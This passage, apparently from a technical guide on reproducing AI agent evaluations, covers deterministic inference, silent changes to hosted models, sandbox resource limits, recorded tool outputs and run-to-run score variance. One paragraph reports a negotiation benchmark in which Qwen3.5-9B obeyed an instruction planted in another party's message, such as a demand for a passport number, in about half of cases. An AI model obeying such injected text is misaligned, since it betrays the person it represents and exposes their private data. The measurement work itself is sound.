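| LMSYS, September 2025 | SGLang | 1.2 to 1.6 times |
| Qi and colleagues, November 2026 | vLLM | 2.2 to 2.5 times |
| Xin and colleagues, November 2026 | SGLang | 1.6 to 6.3 times |
| Xin and colleagues, November 2026 | vLLM | 2.8 to 10.3 times |

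These tests used different models and measured different things. Xin and colleagues measured the time per output token at loads up to the normal mode's maximum, and their largest gaps occurred when slower servers couldn't keep up with the queue. An evaluator who limits the number of parallel attempts should see a smaller slowdown. Both November papers also promote competing systems. Still, it is sensible to expect an evaluation in vLLM's mode to take at least twice as long. If attempts have a time limit, the slower responses could also lower the score.

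The competing systems suggest that most of this slowdown is avoidable. The deterministic modes are slow partly because they use one conservative kernel for each operation. Detent keeps the faster kernels and fixes only the settings that would otherwise change with the batch. In its developers' tests, it took 4% to 17% longer than the normal mode. BlockLock keeps ordinary kernels and gives the protected request the same position and amount of padding in every batch, which made vLLM 5% to 7% slower. *CoRun* (2026) also fixes the shape of the work instead of replacing every kernel. No independent group appears to have tested these systems yet.

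### Where deterministic modes stop working

A deterministic mode covers only one deployment, meaning the same model and software on the same type and number of GPUs. Cooper and colleagues ran three models in ordinary BF16 on A100, L40S and H100 GPUs. Depending on the model and benchmark, the output text differed between at least two of the GPU types for 31% to 100% of problems. Batch-invariant kernels don't prevent this, because different GPUs may still add numbers in different orders or round differently.

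Changing the number of GPUs causes a similar problem. When a model is too large for one GPU, the server splits its matrices among several, and each calculates part of every sum. Splitting a sum into four subtotals instead of two changes the rounding. *CoRun* mentions a set of kernels called TBIK, which avoid this by combining subtotals in the same fixed tree however many GPUs there are. vLLM's mode doesn't guarantee the same output for different numbers of GPUs. Even with a fixed number, it doesn't yet support a few unusual model sizes, though none of the tested models is affected.

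Other requests in the same batch can also change a seeded response. Xin and colleagues found that seeded responses in SGLang's deterministic mode changed in all 20 tests where another request in the batch used temperature zero or top-p, a setting that excludes unlikely tokens. The responses were stable when every request used plain temperature sampling. This could easily affect an evaluation in which the agent runs at temperature 1 and a judging model on the same server runs at zero. Putting the judging model on a separate server would avoid the problem.

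A deterministic mode is worth testing before relying on it. In December 2025, Yang, In and Zhang reported in *Batch-invariance* that none of the small models they tried with vLLM's first batch-invariant code was actually batch-invariant on their machines. LMSYS's own test, which is easy to copy, sends the same prompts repeatedly in batches of different sizes, mixes long prompts with short ones, and counts the different outputs. One prompt gave up to 18 different outputs in 50 trials in SGLang's normal mode, while every prompt gave only one in deterministic mode.

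### Temperature and seed on hosted models

An evaluator using a provider's API can't choose the model's kernels or control the other requests in the batch. Thinking Machines Lab observes that hosted models aren't deterministic in practice, even at temperature zero. Temperature and seed settings control the choice of tokens, but they can't guarantee the same response unless the provider also uses batch-invariant calculations and keeps the model, software and hardware the same.

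Commercial providers have a financial reason not to make output deterministic. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a server on which a single request for deterministic output forced the whole batch to use slower kernels, reducing total throughput by 56%. The paper proposes generating tokens at full speed, checking them with a fixed calculation and regenerating any that differ, so that only the requests that need determinism are slowed down.

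The settings a service accepts, and what it guarantees about them, can differ between models, so an evaluator has to check the documentation for the exact model and record the date. The evaluator can also easily test for variation by sending one saved request many times and comparing the responses. The responses have to be long, because a test with 100 tokens would have found no variation in the Feynman experiment. The requests should also be spread over several days, because server load changes. Even if 20 responses are identical, the model could still give a different one up to about 14% of the time.

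### Exact re-runs of an agent

A deterministic server gives the same response only if it receives the same request. In an agent evaluation, each request after the first contains the output of earlier tool calls, so an exact re-run also needs every tool output to match. Even a small difference, such as the new login expiry times in Liu and Lu's replays or the running time that a test suite prints, is enough to prevent an exact re-run.

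The harness can also introduce differences. Cooper and colleagues found that the standard prompt template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date. When their runs spanned two days, the model appeared to answer up to 37.6% of problems differently on different GPUs. The differences disappeared once they fixed the date, which showed that the cause was the changed prompt rather than the hardware.

Deterministic serving is still useful when the tools vary, because it rules out the model as the reason two attempts diverge. On an ordinary server, the cause could be the model, the sandbox or the harness. On a server that has passed a determinism test, the evaluator can find the first request that differs between the two transcripts and see which tool output or part of the prompt changed.

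### A fixed answer is still one draw

Making a server deterministic doesn't make its answers more typical or more accurate. The batch-invariant kernels produced the same text about Feynman 1,000 times, while the ordinary server had produced 80 different texts from the same model and prompt. The text a deterministic server returns depends on an arbitrary choice about the order of addition. Detent and SGLang's deterministic mode both give stable answers to GSM8K at a given setting, but their answers sometimes differ from each other. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, their scores were 94.2% and 93.6% at two of the three loads, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

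If an agent solves 50 of 100 tasks on a deterministic server, with tools that also behave identically, it will solve the same 50 in every later run. Like reusing responses from a shared cache, repeating the run doesn't reduce the uncertainty about how the agent would do with a slightly different prompt, a different GPU or a new set of similar tasks.

In deterministic mode, SGLang uses the seed 42 for any request that doesn't specify one. If an evaluator runs five epochs at temperature 0.7 without setting separate seeds, the five attempts at each task will be identical until a tool output differs, so they won't be the independent attempts the evaluator may have expected.

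Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling at a temperature above zero over several runs and reporting the average with error bars. For evaluators who can do only one run at temperature zero, they recommend FP32. With a deterministic server, the evaluator can give each epoch its own seed and record it in the log. The epochs then differ from each other, but anyone with the same deployment and the same tool outputs can repeat each one exactly.

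## Hosted models, tools and websites that change between runs

A provider can change a hosted model between two runs or in the middle of one. The websites and software packages that an agent uses change too. Two runs a few months apart can therefore give different scores even if nobody has changed the evaluation's code.

### Model names, redirects and retirement

Naming a fixed model version, such as `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, instead of an alias avoids planned upgrades, but the provider can still change the serving software, hardware or arithmetic precision.

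Sometimes a host serves a different model under the same name. In January 2026, Together AI, a company that hosts open models, redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detected the switch from the model's answers and matched it to an entry in the company's changelog. An evaluator who reran an old configuration file after the switch would have measured a model about twice the size without seeing an error.

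When a provider retires a model completely, outsiders can't get new responses from it. They can still re-score saved transcripts and replay recorded actions in a fresh sandbox, but they can't do exact re-runs or statistical replications. An evaluator who knows the retirement date can prepare by saving the raw requests and responses, and by running more epochs if the score has a wide margin of error. The evaluator can also run the old model and its successor on the same harness while both are available. If the successor later scores 5 points higher on a revised harness than it did on the original, the evaluator knows that the old model's score isn't directly comparable with scores from the revised harness.

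Open models avoid this problem only if the evaluator downloads the weights, because a company that hosts an open model can withdraw or replace it like any other.

### Faults at the provider

Hosted models can also get worse by accident. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in how the company served Claude in August and September 2025:

- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer conversations. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread the load made it more common, and it reached 16% in the worst hour.
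- From 25 August, a configuration error occasionally made very unlikely tokens probable. An English question could get an answer with Thai or Chinese characters in it, and code could contain obvious syntax errors.
- A compiler bug sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration. It appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, so a prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

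The misrouting matters particularly for agents because it was "sticky", meaning that once a conversation reached the wrong server, later requests tended to go there too. If each request had an independent 16% chance of misrouting, nearly every attempt with 31 model calls would include at least one misrouted request. With completely sticky routing, only 16% of attempts would be affected, but every request in them would be misrouted. If misrouting lowered the success rate of those attempts from 60% to 40%, the overall score would fall by about 3 points.

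The effect also depended on which platform served the model. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. The configuration error affected only Anthropic's own service. Evaluators therefore have to log the platform as well as the model.

Anthropic's own evaluations did not detect the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. This suggests many benchmark scores changed little. But Anthropic admits it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, so a shift of a few points could have gone unnoticed.

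Evaluators can compare the timestamps in their logs with a provider's incident reports, but those reports may come late. Anthropic announced on 12 September 2025, in the public status page entry *Model output quality*, that it had identified the causes of problems with output quality. Its postmortem, published on 17 September, dates the misrouting of requests to 5 August. Someone who ran an evaluation on 6 August would have had to check again six weeks later to find this out.

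### Scaffolds that update themselves

Many evaluators use a provider's own scaffold, such as Claude Code, which can change while the model stays the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints from spring 2026 to three such changes. They did not affect the company's API, which other scaffolds use to reach the model.

| Change in Claude Code | Dates | Effect |
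|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort went from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Users found it less intelligent |
| After an hour's inactivity, a bug removed earlier reasoning on every later turn | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices |
| A new instruction limited the length of the model's text | 16 to 20 April | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

Evaluators can avoid the first problem by setting the reasoning effort explicitly. Avoiding the other two requires keeping the scaffold at one version. If the harness installs the latest Claude Code in every new container, a run that lasts several days can include attempts with different versions.

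A quick test before each upgrade may not be enough. The length limit passed several weeks of internal testing, and Anthropic found the 3% drop only when it removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations.

### Testing whether an API still serves the same model

Outsiders can look for unannounced changes by sending the same short request repeatedly. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and ask for one token. Some APIs also return the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These vary slightly from one request to the next because of rounding, so the test compares averages from two periods:

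*S* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|

Here *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are token *i*'s average log probability in each period, and *n* is the number of distinct tokens that appeared. To test whether *S* is larger than chance would produce, the method pools the samples from both periods, splits them at random many times and recalculates *S* for each split.

The researchers tested 189 endpoints (a model at a particular provider) every hour for up to several months. To limit false alarms, they counted a change only if *S* exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, a rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes came at random at this rate, an endpoint would have about a 35% chance of changing between two runs six months apart.

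The rate varied between providers, from 2.2 changes a year at Fireworks to none at OpenAI. The OpenAI result covers only 6.9 endpoint-years, so it is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.4 a year. All but three of the changes affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be the most stable.

None of the four providers that Chauvin and colleagues contacted confirmed a change. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, while Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said that it makes changes regularly. The test can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. It can detect a single step of fine-tuning, which would probably have no visible effect on a benchmark score. An alarm is a reason to rerun some tasks, but it doesn't show that the old score is wrong.

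Only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return log probabilities. The method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, called B3IT, needs only the text. It uses prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely answer. At temperature zero, such a prompt sometimes gives one token and sometimes the other, and even a tiny change to the model can break the tie. The method works as follows:

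1. Send many random one-token prompts three times each, and keep five that give more than one answer.
2. Collect 50 answers to each of the five, as a reference.
3. Later, collect three new answers to each and compare them with the reference.

Chauvin and colleagues ran this test daily on 53 inexpensive endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes in 8 of them, including the redirected Mistral model. Even hourly tests would cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year, so an evaluator can afford to test a model before, during and after a run. Testing has to start before the first attempt because the evaluator can't collect reference answers from the original model once it has changed.

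A brief test can miss a fault that affects few requests. In early August 2025, 0.8% of requests went to the wrong server. At that rate, there is an 89% chance that all 15 requests in a test would go to the right server.

### Memory, processors and time

The machine that runs the sandbox can also change a score. Anthropic tested different resource limits on Terminal-Bench because its scores didn't match the official leaderboard, and found that the success rate was 6 points higher with the loosest limits than with the strictest.

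Anthropic ran its containers on Kubernetes, software that manages containers across many machines. Kubernetes has separate settings for the memory it reserves for a container and the limit at which it kills the container. Anthropic had set both to the figure in the benchmark's specifications, so a brief spike in memory use could end an attempt. The leaderboard used a different sandbox provider, which tolerated such spikes.

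The extra resources prevented crashes and also helped attempts that wouldn't have crashed. With no limit instead of three times the specified resources, infrastructure errors were 1.6 points lower, but the success rate was almost 4 points higher. Even if every attempt saved from a crash had succeeded, those attempts would account for less than half of the gain.

Anthropic also varied the memory available for 227 SWE-bench problems, with 10 attempts at each. The score rose with every increase in memory and was 1.54 points higher at five times the original amount. If each setting had 2,270 attempts, the standard error of this difference could be as high as 1.5 points, so the evidence for an effect is weaker than on Terminal-Bench. A smaller effect is plausible because SWE-bench tasks need fewer resources.

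Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both the reserved amount and the limit, far enough apart to absorb spikes but close enough that scores at the two levels don't differ by more than noise. For example, a task that needs 2 GB of memory could have 2 GB reserved and a limit of 6 GB. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, scores with a limit of three times the specification didn't differ significantly from scores at the specification (p = 0.40), though this doesn't prove that the extra memory had no effect. Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to set the time, processor and memory limits in version 4.0, and reports fewer time-outs and errors than in version 3.0.

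Network bandwidth, the number of parallel attempts and the health of the cluster are harder to control, and Anthropic lists all three as possible influences on results. Its engineers have also seen pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, but they haven't measured this effect. Slower responses matter when an attempt has a time limit. Anthropic suggests running evaluations at several times and on several days, and being sceptical of leaderboard differences of less than 3 points unless the set-ups are documented and match.

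### Fixing the software in the sandbox

Naming a container image by its digest fixes the starting files, but the publisher can still delete the image, so the evaluator should also save a copy. Saving only the Dockerfile, the recipe for building the image, is much less reliable. If the recipe installs "Python and the latest pytest", each rebuild can produce a different image.

Even with a fixed image, the packages an agent downloads can differ between runs. Running `pip install pandas` installs whichever version is current that day. If a new release removes a function the agent uses, a solution that worked in March will fail in September. The evaluator can prevent this with a private copy of the package index, frozen on a particular date. Blocking network access also prevents it, but makes the task harder for agents that need extra packages.

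Terminal-Bench treats pinning a dependency as a minor change, which raises only the last part of the version number and means that older scores can be reused. This is reasonable if the evaluator pins the version that the earlier attempts used. If the package was updated before it was pinned, some of those attempts may have used a different version, and the evaluator should rerun a few of them to check.

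### Copies of websites and fixed search collections

Live websites change their prices, layouts and search results, and some show different pages to different visitors. A website may also block an agent it misidentifies as a malicious bot. A failure can therefore come from the website instead of the agent. A website may also later publish the answer to a task.

Saving a website's pages is simple and works for tasks that only involve reading, as long as the agent stays on the saved pages. If the agent has to search, log in or place an order, the evaluator has to run a working copy of the site with its own database. The evaluator also has to reset this database before each attempt, because an order from one attempt could change the stock available in the next.

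WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, provides such working sites, including a shop, a discussion forum and a software-development platform. Even these can be unreliable, because a copy with fixed content still runs on a server that can be slow or overloaded. In *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026) left out WebArena's map site because of reliability problems, as earlier researchers had done. They note that time-outs and pages that fail to load can change the outcome of an attempt regardless of what the agent decides.

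The evaluator can replace live web search with a local search program and a fixed collection of documents. The same query then returns the same results, as long as the ranking software and its settings don't change. The evaluator can also remove documents that contain the benchmark's answers, which would have prevented the leaks in AssistantBench.

The choice of documents affects how difficult the task is. If the evaluator builds the collection from pages that earlier agents visited, it will contain the useful sources those agents found but few of the millions of irrelevant pages that make real searches hard. It may also lack a good source that only a better agent would have found. Adding many unrelated documents makes the search more realistic but doesn't supply the missing sources.

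### Simulated clocks

Time affects a task when links expire, services limit the rate of requests or the agent has to work out what "next Tuesday" means. The simplest control is to start every sandbox at the same date and time. But if the agent has internet access, a date in the past can break secure connections, because a website's current security certificate may appear not to be valid yet. If the clock is stopped, a program that waits five seconds before trying again will wait forever.

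With a virtual clock, the time in a task doesn't depend on the real date or the machine's speed. The clock moves forward by fixed amounts when the agent does something, such as 8 seconds for every download. The evaluator has to build the task's services to use this clock, so the clock is much easier to add to a simulated service than to an ordinary website.

### Replaying recorded tool outputs

Some services are impossible to copy, such as a commercial search engine. The evaluator can record their outputs instead. This is the reverse of caching model responses, because the model now runs live and the tool outputs come from storage:

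1. During the original attempt, the harness runs each tool call normally and saves the tool's name, its arguments and its output.
2. In a later attempt, the model makes a tool call, and the harness looks for the same tool and arguments in the recording.
3. If it finds a match, the harness returns the saved output without using the tool.
4. If there is no match, the harness has nothing to return.

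The two Django attempts show how a replay can break at the first tool call. Suppose the harness recorded the failed attempt, in which the agent first searched a single file. In the successful attempt, the agent first searched a whole directory. The recording contains no output for the directory search, so the replay would break there, even though the new attempt was on course to succeed.

The harness could stop there and discard the attempt, but this would bias the score because only attempts that follow the recorded route would count. A new model would have to imitate the old one to get a score.

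If a command has no saved output, running it live keeps the attempt going. For a web search, this mixes results from different dates, which may be acceptable if the log marks them. In a sandbox, it can cause serious errors. If the harness returned saved outputs for the first ten commands without running them, a file the agent appears to have edited may still be in its original state. It is therefore better to run all sandbox commands for real and use recordings only for outside services.

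A language model could also invent a plausible output for the missing call. But if the agent asks for a company's revenue and receives an invented figure, the scorer may mark the agent's answer wrong even though the agent used the tool correctly.

A recorded tool result can also be wrong for a new attempt even when the command matches. Programmers often run the same test command before and after an edit, so a harness that matches only the command may return "all tests passed" from the recorded attempt even though the new agent's edit is wrong. Requiring all earlier tool calls to match would prevent this, but then few long attempts would stay within the recording, as with cached model responses.

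Recordings work best for tools whose output depends only on the request, such as a search or a lookup of past exchange rates. Recording many attempts by different models makes it more likely that a new call will match a recorded one. The evaluator should report how many of each model's calls had no match, since a high number could explain a low score.

### ContractBench

*CONTRACTBENCH* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence of how repeatable agents are when the environment is almost completely under control. The benchmark has 33 tasks in which agents have to use links, passwords and similar items before they expire and copy them exactly.

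In one task, the agent receives three download links that last 10, 30 and 60 seconds, and each download takes 8 seconds. An agent that starts with the link that expires first can get all three files. With a real clock, that link would expire if the model took 15 seconds to respond before the first download. The benchmark uses a virtual clock to prevent such failures. A seed fixes everything random in the environment, such as the order of the files, and the harness saves a SHA-256 hash of each attempt's trace. If two attempts have different hashes, their traces diverged, but the hashes don't show where.

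To check the environment, Wang and colleagues ran a reference solution for every task with 10 seeds, and all 330 attempts passed. They then examined 733 model-task combinations, usually with three attempts each and with the models at temperature zero. In 86.6% of the combinations, every attempt gave the same result. Most of the variation in the other 98 came from eight tasks with features such as tight deadlines, request limits or long chains of steps.

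Wang and colleagues attribute all the remaining variation to the agents' own choices, such as how long to wait before repeating a request. They are probably right about most of it, since hosted models vary even at temperature zero. But the harness also ends each attempt after 600 seconds of real time, so a slow provider could still turn a success into a failure.

The 86.6% also depends on how hard the tasks are. If a model has an independent chance *p* of solving a task on each attempt, three attempts give the same result with probability

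*p*³ + (1 − *p*)³

If a model has probability *p* of solving a task, three independent attempts will all succeed or all fail 25% of the time when *p* = 50%, but 86% of the time when *p* = 5%. A model that nearly always fails will therefore look highly repeatable in any environment. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, succeeded in only 7.1% of its attempts. Agreement between attempts is better evidence that the environment is controlled when it comes from models that solve some tasks reliably and fail others.

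### Are frozen environments too artificial?

A frozen environment leaves out difficulties that agents meet in real use. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their virtual clock makes runs more reproducible but less realistic, because it removes network delays and variation in how services respond. They advise testing agents under real-time conditions before using them. Hajimiri and colleagues cite an experiment in which realistic network failures significantly reduced agents' success on WebArena and two other web benchmarks. A score from a frozen environment may therefore overstate how well an agent would do on the real internet.

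A controlled environment can include many of these difficulties. ContractBench reproduces five faults that occur in real software, including tools that cut off long inputs and programs that change the characters in a web address. The evaluator can switch each fault on or off and measure its effect. A benchmark could likewise make the fourth page request fail in every attempt. This would test how different agents recover from the same failure, but not how they handle faults the designer never thought of.

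Frozen tasks also become less useful over time. Agents may learn the answers from published solutions, and old software becomes less typical of current work. Terminal-Bench removed two tasks from version 4.0 because their solutions were public, and two more because all the latest models could solve them every time. Regular updates keep a benchmark relevant, but each new version requires new runs before its scores are comparable.

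A controlled environment is usually better for comparing two agents, because changes in live websites could easily affect the results more than the difference between the agents does. Estimating how often an agent will succeed in practice also requires live attempts. Running both agents on the same task at the same time makes a live comparison fairer, since a redesigned page or a slow server is likely to affect both. Saving the pages they see lets others check whether a failure came from the agent or the website, even after the website has changed.

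## How much scores vary between runs, and how many runs are needed

An agent's choices vary between runs even when the evaluator keeps the model version, software and websites the same, so a second run usually gives a slightly different score. Evaluators need to know how much scores vary before they can judge whether one agent is better than another or whether a replication has succeeded.

### Ten runs each on SWE-bench Verified

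Bjarnason and colleagues collected their 60,000 attempts, including the two Django attempts, to measure this variation. They tested three open models: Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (a version of Qwen3-32B trained further for use in coding agents) and Devstral-2, a coding model with 123 billion parameters. They ran each model in two scaffolds, the minimal nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym, and at two temperatures, the model's recommended setting and zero. They ran each of the 12 configurations ten times on all 500 tasks.

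The table shows the average score and the standard deviation across the ten runs, in percentage points.

| Model | Temperature | nano-agent | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 23.9% ± 1.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 16.4% ± 1.2 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 1.0 | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 34.4% ± 1.5 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | 0.2 | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 34.9% ± 1.5 |
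| Devstral-2 | 0 | 63.8% ± 1.6 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. For example, Qwen3-32B scored between 19.8% and 25.2% in R2E-Gym at temperature zero, so a single run could have given any score in that range. The gap between best and worst tends to grow with the number of runs, so the standard deviation is more useful for planning. Its median across configurations was 1.5 points.

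Setting the temperature to zero, as an evaluator might do for repeatability, didn't make the scores more stable. The standard deviation was higher than at the recommended temperature in four of the six comparisons and the same in the other two, though with ten runs each, the increases could be due to chance. Temperature zero also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points in nano-agent and 15 in R2E-Gym.

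At temperature zero, attempts diverged later. With DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median position of the first different token moved from 5 to 56, and with Qwen3-32B it moved from 9 to 32. These positions are still within the first 1% of the transcript, so nearly all of the transcript can still differ between attempts.

The study doesn't show how compaction affects the variation, because neither scaffold shortens the conversation. Its models are also much weaker than the best ones of late 2026. In February 2026, after an audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI reported that some tests reject correct solutions and that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. Such faults may make scores look more stable than they should, because a task whose tests reject every correct solution fails every time.

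### Solving a task once and solving it every time

Several attempts at each task also show how consistent an agent is. *Pass@1* is the average chance of solving a task in one attempt, which is the ordinary score averaged over all runs. If an agent made *m* attempts at a task and *c* of them succeeded, the estimates of pass@k (at least one success in *k* attempts) and pass^k (success in all *k*) for that task are

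pass@k = 1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*)/C(*m*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*)/C(*m*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, or zero if *b* is larger than *a*. The benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

Suppose an agent makes four attempts at a task and two succeed. Of the six possible pairs of attempts, five include at least one success, so pass@2 is 5/6, or 83%. Only one pair has two successes, so pass^2 is 1/6, or 17%. If the benchmark has two more tasks, one that the agent always solves and one that it never solves, the averages over the three tasks are 50% for pass@1, 61% for pass@2 and 39% for pass^2.

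A common shortcut is to substitute the observed success rate of one half for *p* in 1 − (1 − *p*)², which gives 75% for this task instead of 83%. On average, this shortcut underestimates pass@k and overestimates pass^k.

For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym at temperature 1.0, Bjarnason and colleagues report a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. In five attempts per task, the agent typically solves 15.5% of the tasks every time, fails 47.1% every time and gets mixed results on the other 37.4%. If every task had the same 34.4% chance of success, pass@5 would be 88% and pass^5 would be below 1%, so the tasks must differ greatly in difficulty for this agent.

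Consistency between runs depends on the scaffold as well as the model. Devstral-2 was more consistent in nano-agent than in R2E-Gym. In nano-agent, it had a pass@1 of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%, a gain of 12.7 points from pass@1 to pass@5. In R2E-Gym at temperature zero, it gained 24.9 points from pass@1 to pass@5, the largest gain in the study.

Which measure matters depends on how people will use the agent. Pass@5 is relevant to a programmer who can run five attempts and use tests to identify a correct one. Pass^5 is more relevant to a company that lets an agent answer customers without supervision, since every failure affects a customer. Neither measure means much if the five attempts share a response cache, because then they aren't independent.

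### Stable totals with changing verdicts

These figures also show how many individual verdicts change between two runs. If an agent has a chance *p* of solving a task, five independent attempts give a mixed result with probability

1 − *p*⁵ − (1 − *p*)⁵ = 5*p*(1 − *p*)[1 − *p*(1 − *p*)]

and two attempts give opposite verdicts with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). Since *p*(1 − *p*) is at most ¼, the chance of opposite verdicts is always between 40% and 53% of the chance of a mixed result. For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, 37.4% of tasks give mixed results, so two runs should disagree on 15% to 20% of the tasks, or 75 to 100 of the 500.

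The score changes much less because most of these changes cancel out. If 47 tasks go from failure to success and 43 go from success to failure, 90 verdicts have changed but the score rises by only 0.8 points.

This matters to developers who compare results before and after a change to their agent. Even if the change had no effect, about 40 tasks the agent used to solve may now fail, and the developers may start looking for the cause. One run's failures are also a poor guide to what the agent can't do, so developers who want to study particular tasks need several attempts at each one.

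The same reasoning predicts how much the total should vary. If the tasks succeed or fail independently of one another, the standard deviation of the score is

√[Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)]/*N*

For this configuration, the formula gives 1.2 to 1.4 points, close to the measured 1.5. A much larger measured value would suggest that something had affected whole runs, such as a fault at the model's provider.

### Newer models and other kinds of task

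Studies of newer models have found similar or larger variation. The largest variation was on benchmarks with few tasks, as the formula predicts.

*EvoWeb* (Nukrai, Alon and colleagues, 2026) had agents build 32 web applications through ten successive requests each, and ran seven closed models three times each. On a scale of 0 to 100, the standard deviation across runs ranged from 0.4 points for Claude Fable 5 to 4.3 for GPT-5.6 Luna, with 2.3 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.7 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These values divide the sum of squared deviations by three, the number of runs; the usual estimate divides by two and would be 22% higher.

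Bad luck early in an attempt lowers the score on this benchmark more than bad luck later. The score represents users who give up once the quality falls below what they will tolerate, so a poor result on one request reduces the credit for all later ones. An agent that gets half marks on one of ten requests and full marks on the other nine scores 50 if the half marks come on the first request and 95 if they come on the last.

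Three runs give only a rough estimate of how much scores vary. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could plausibly be from half the estimate to about six times the estimate. Fable 5's true standard deviation could be as high as 3 points, so its apparent stability may be due to chance. With ten runs, an estimate of 1.5 points is consistent with true values from about 1.0 to 2.7.

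Partial scores can show how much an agent's attempts at the same task differ. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 106 office tasks that often take more than 100 steps across several business applications. Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned 0%, 21% and 68% of the points in three attempts at handling an employee's grievance. Qwen 3.6 Plus earned 80%, 70% and 10% on an expense claim. Shi and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how much scores typically vary. Across all the tasks, the best of three attempts scored about 8 points higher on average than a single attempt, for the four models tested three times.

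Shi and colleagues attribute the differences between runs to early decisions, such as which application to open first, because an agent that spends 50 steps on an unproductive approach may have too few left to recover. They rule out the environment as a cause because they reset it before each run. But a reset only makes the starting state the same, and a page that loads slowly later could still affect an attempt.

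Overall success rates varied least between runs on a large benchmark of negotiations. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested agents that bargain on a person's behalf over refunds, rents and similar matters. An attempt succeeds if the agent gets the right outcome without breaking its duties to that person, for example by revealing private information. Liu ran each of two models on 1,435 scenarios with three different seeds. Gemma-4-E4B succeeded in 54%, 54% and 56% of them, and Qwen3.5-9B in 30%, 30% and 29%.

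In some scenarios, the other party's message contains a planted instruction, such as a demand for a passport number. Qwen3.5-9B obeyed it in 57%, 46% and 47% of cases across three runs. This rate varies more than the overall score because there are only about 200 such scenarios. Evaluators who report results for small categories should therefore calculate a separate margin of error for each one.

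| Study | Size of each score's test | Runs | Standard deviation, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu | 1,435 scenarios | 3 | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Bjarnason and colleagues | 500 tasks | 10 | 0.7 to 1.8 |
| Hajimiri and colleagues, separate WebArena sites | 106 to 187 tasks | 3 | 0.5 to 4.8 |
| Nukrai and colleagues | 32 applications | 3 | 0.4 to 4.3 |

### Uncertainty about the choice of tasks

All these standard deviations measure how much a score might change if the agent repeated the same tasks, not how it would do on other tasks of the same kind. Nukrai and colleagues point out that their figures leave out variation from the choice of the 32 applications. If the average score varied between applications with a standard deviation of 20 points, choosing 32 of them at random would add a standard error of 20/√32, or 3.5 points, about nine times Fable 5's run-to-run standard deviation.

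Let *B* be the variance in the chance of success between tasks, and *W* the average of *p*(1 − *p*), which measures how much the verdict on one task varies. If the *N* tasks are a random sample and the agent attempts each one *m* times, the standard error of the score is

√[(*B* + *W*/*m*)/*N*]

More attempts reduce only the part of the standard error that comes from *W*. For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, *B* is about 0.14 and *W* about 0.09. The standard error is 2.1 points with one run and 1.7 with ten, and more runs cannot bring it below about 1.6. If we care only about these 500 tasks, *B* does not contribute, and ten runs reduce the standard error from about 1.5 points to 0.5.

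One run is enough to estimate the combined uncertainty. When *m* is 1, the formula becomes √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*], where *p* is the overall score and *N* is the number of tasks, so anyone who knows both can calculate it. For a score of 34.4% on 500 tasks, the 95% margin of error is about ±4 points.

This margin is too narrow if the tasks resemble one another. Liu's 1,435 scenarios consist of 205 situations, each with seven versions in which the other party uses different tactics. Liu therefore calculated the margins by resampling whole situations, which gave about ±4 points for Gemma-4-E4B. Treating all the scenarios as independent would have given ±2.6. SWE-bench has a similar problem because its tasks come from only 12 projects.

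### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose two agents are equally good, and each agent's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If each runs once, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 1.5√2, or about 2.1 points. Their scores will differ by at least 2 points about 35% of the time and by at least 3 points about 16% of the time.

To find the number of runs that would reveal a real difference, the evaluator has to choose three things:

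- The smallest difference worth detecting, Δ.
- The significance level, which is the chance of reporting a difference when there is none. At 5%, the corresponding value *z*₁ is 1.96.
- The power, which is the chance of detecting a difference of size Δ if it exists. At 80%, the value *z*₂ is 0.84.

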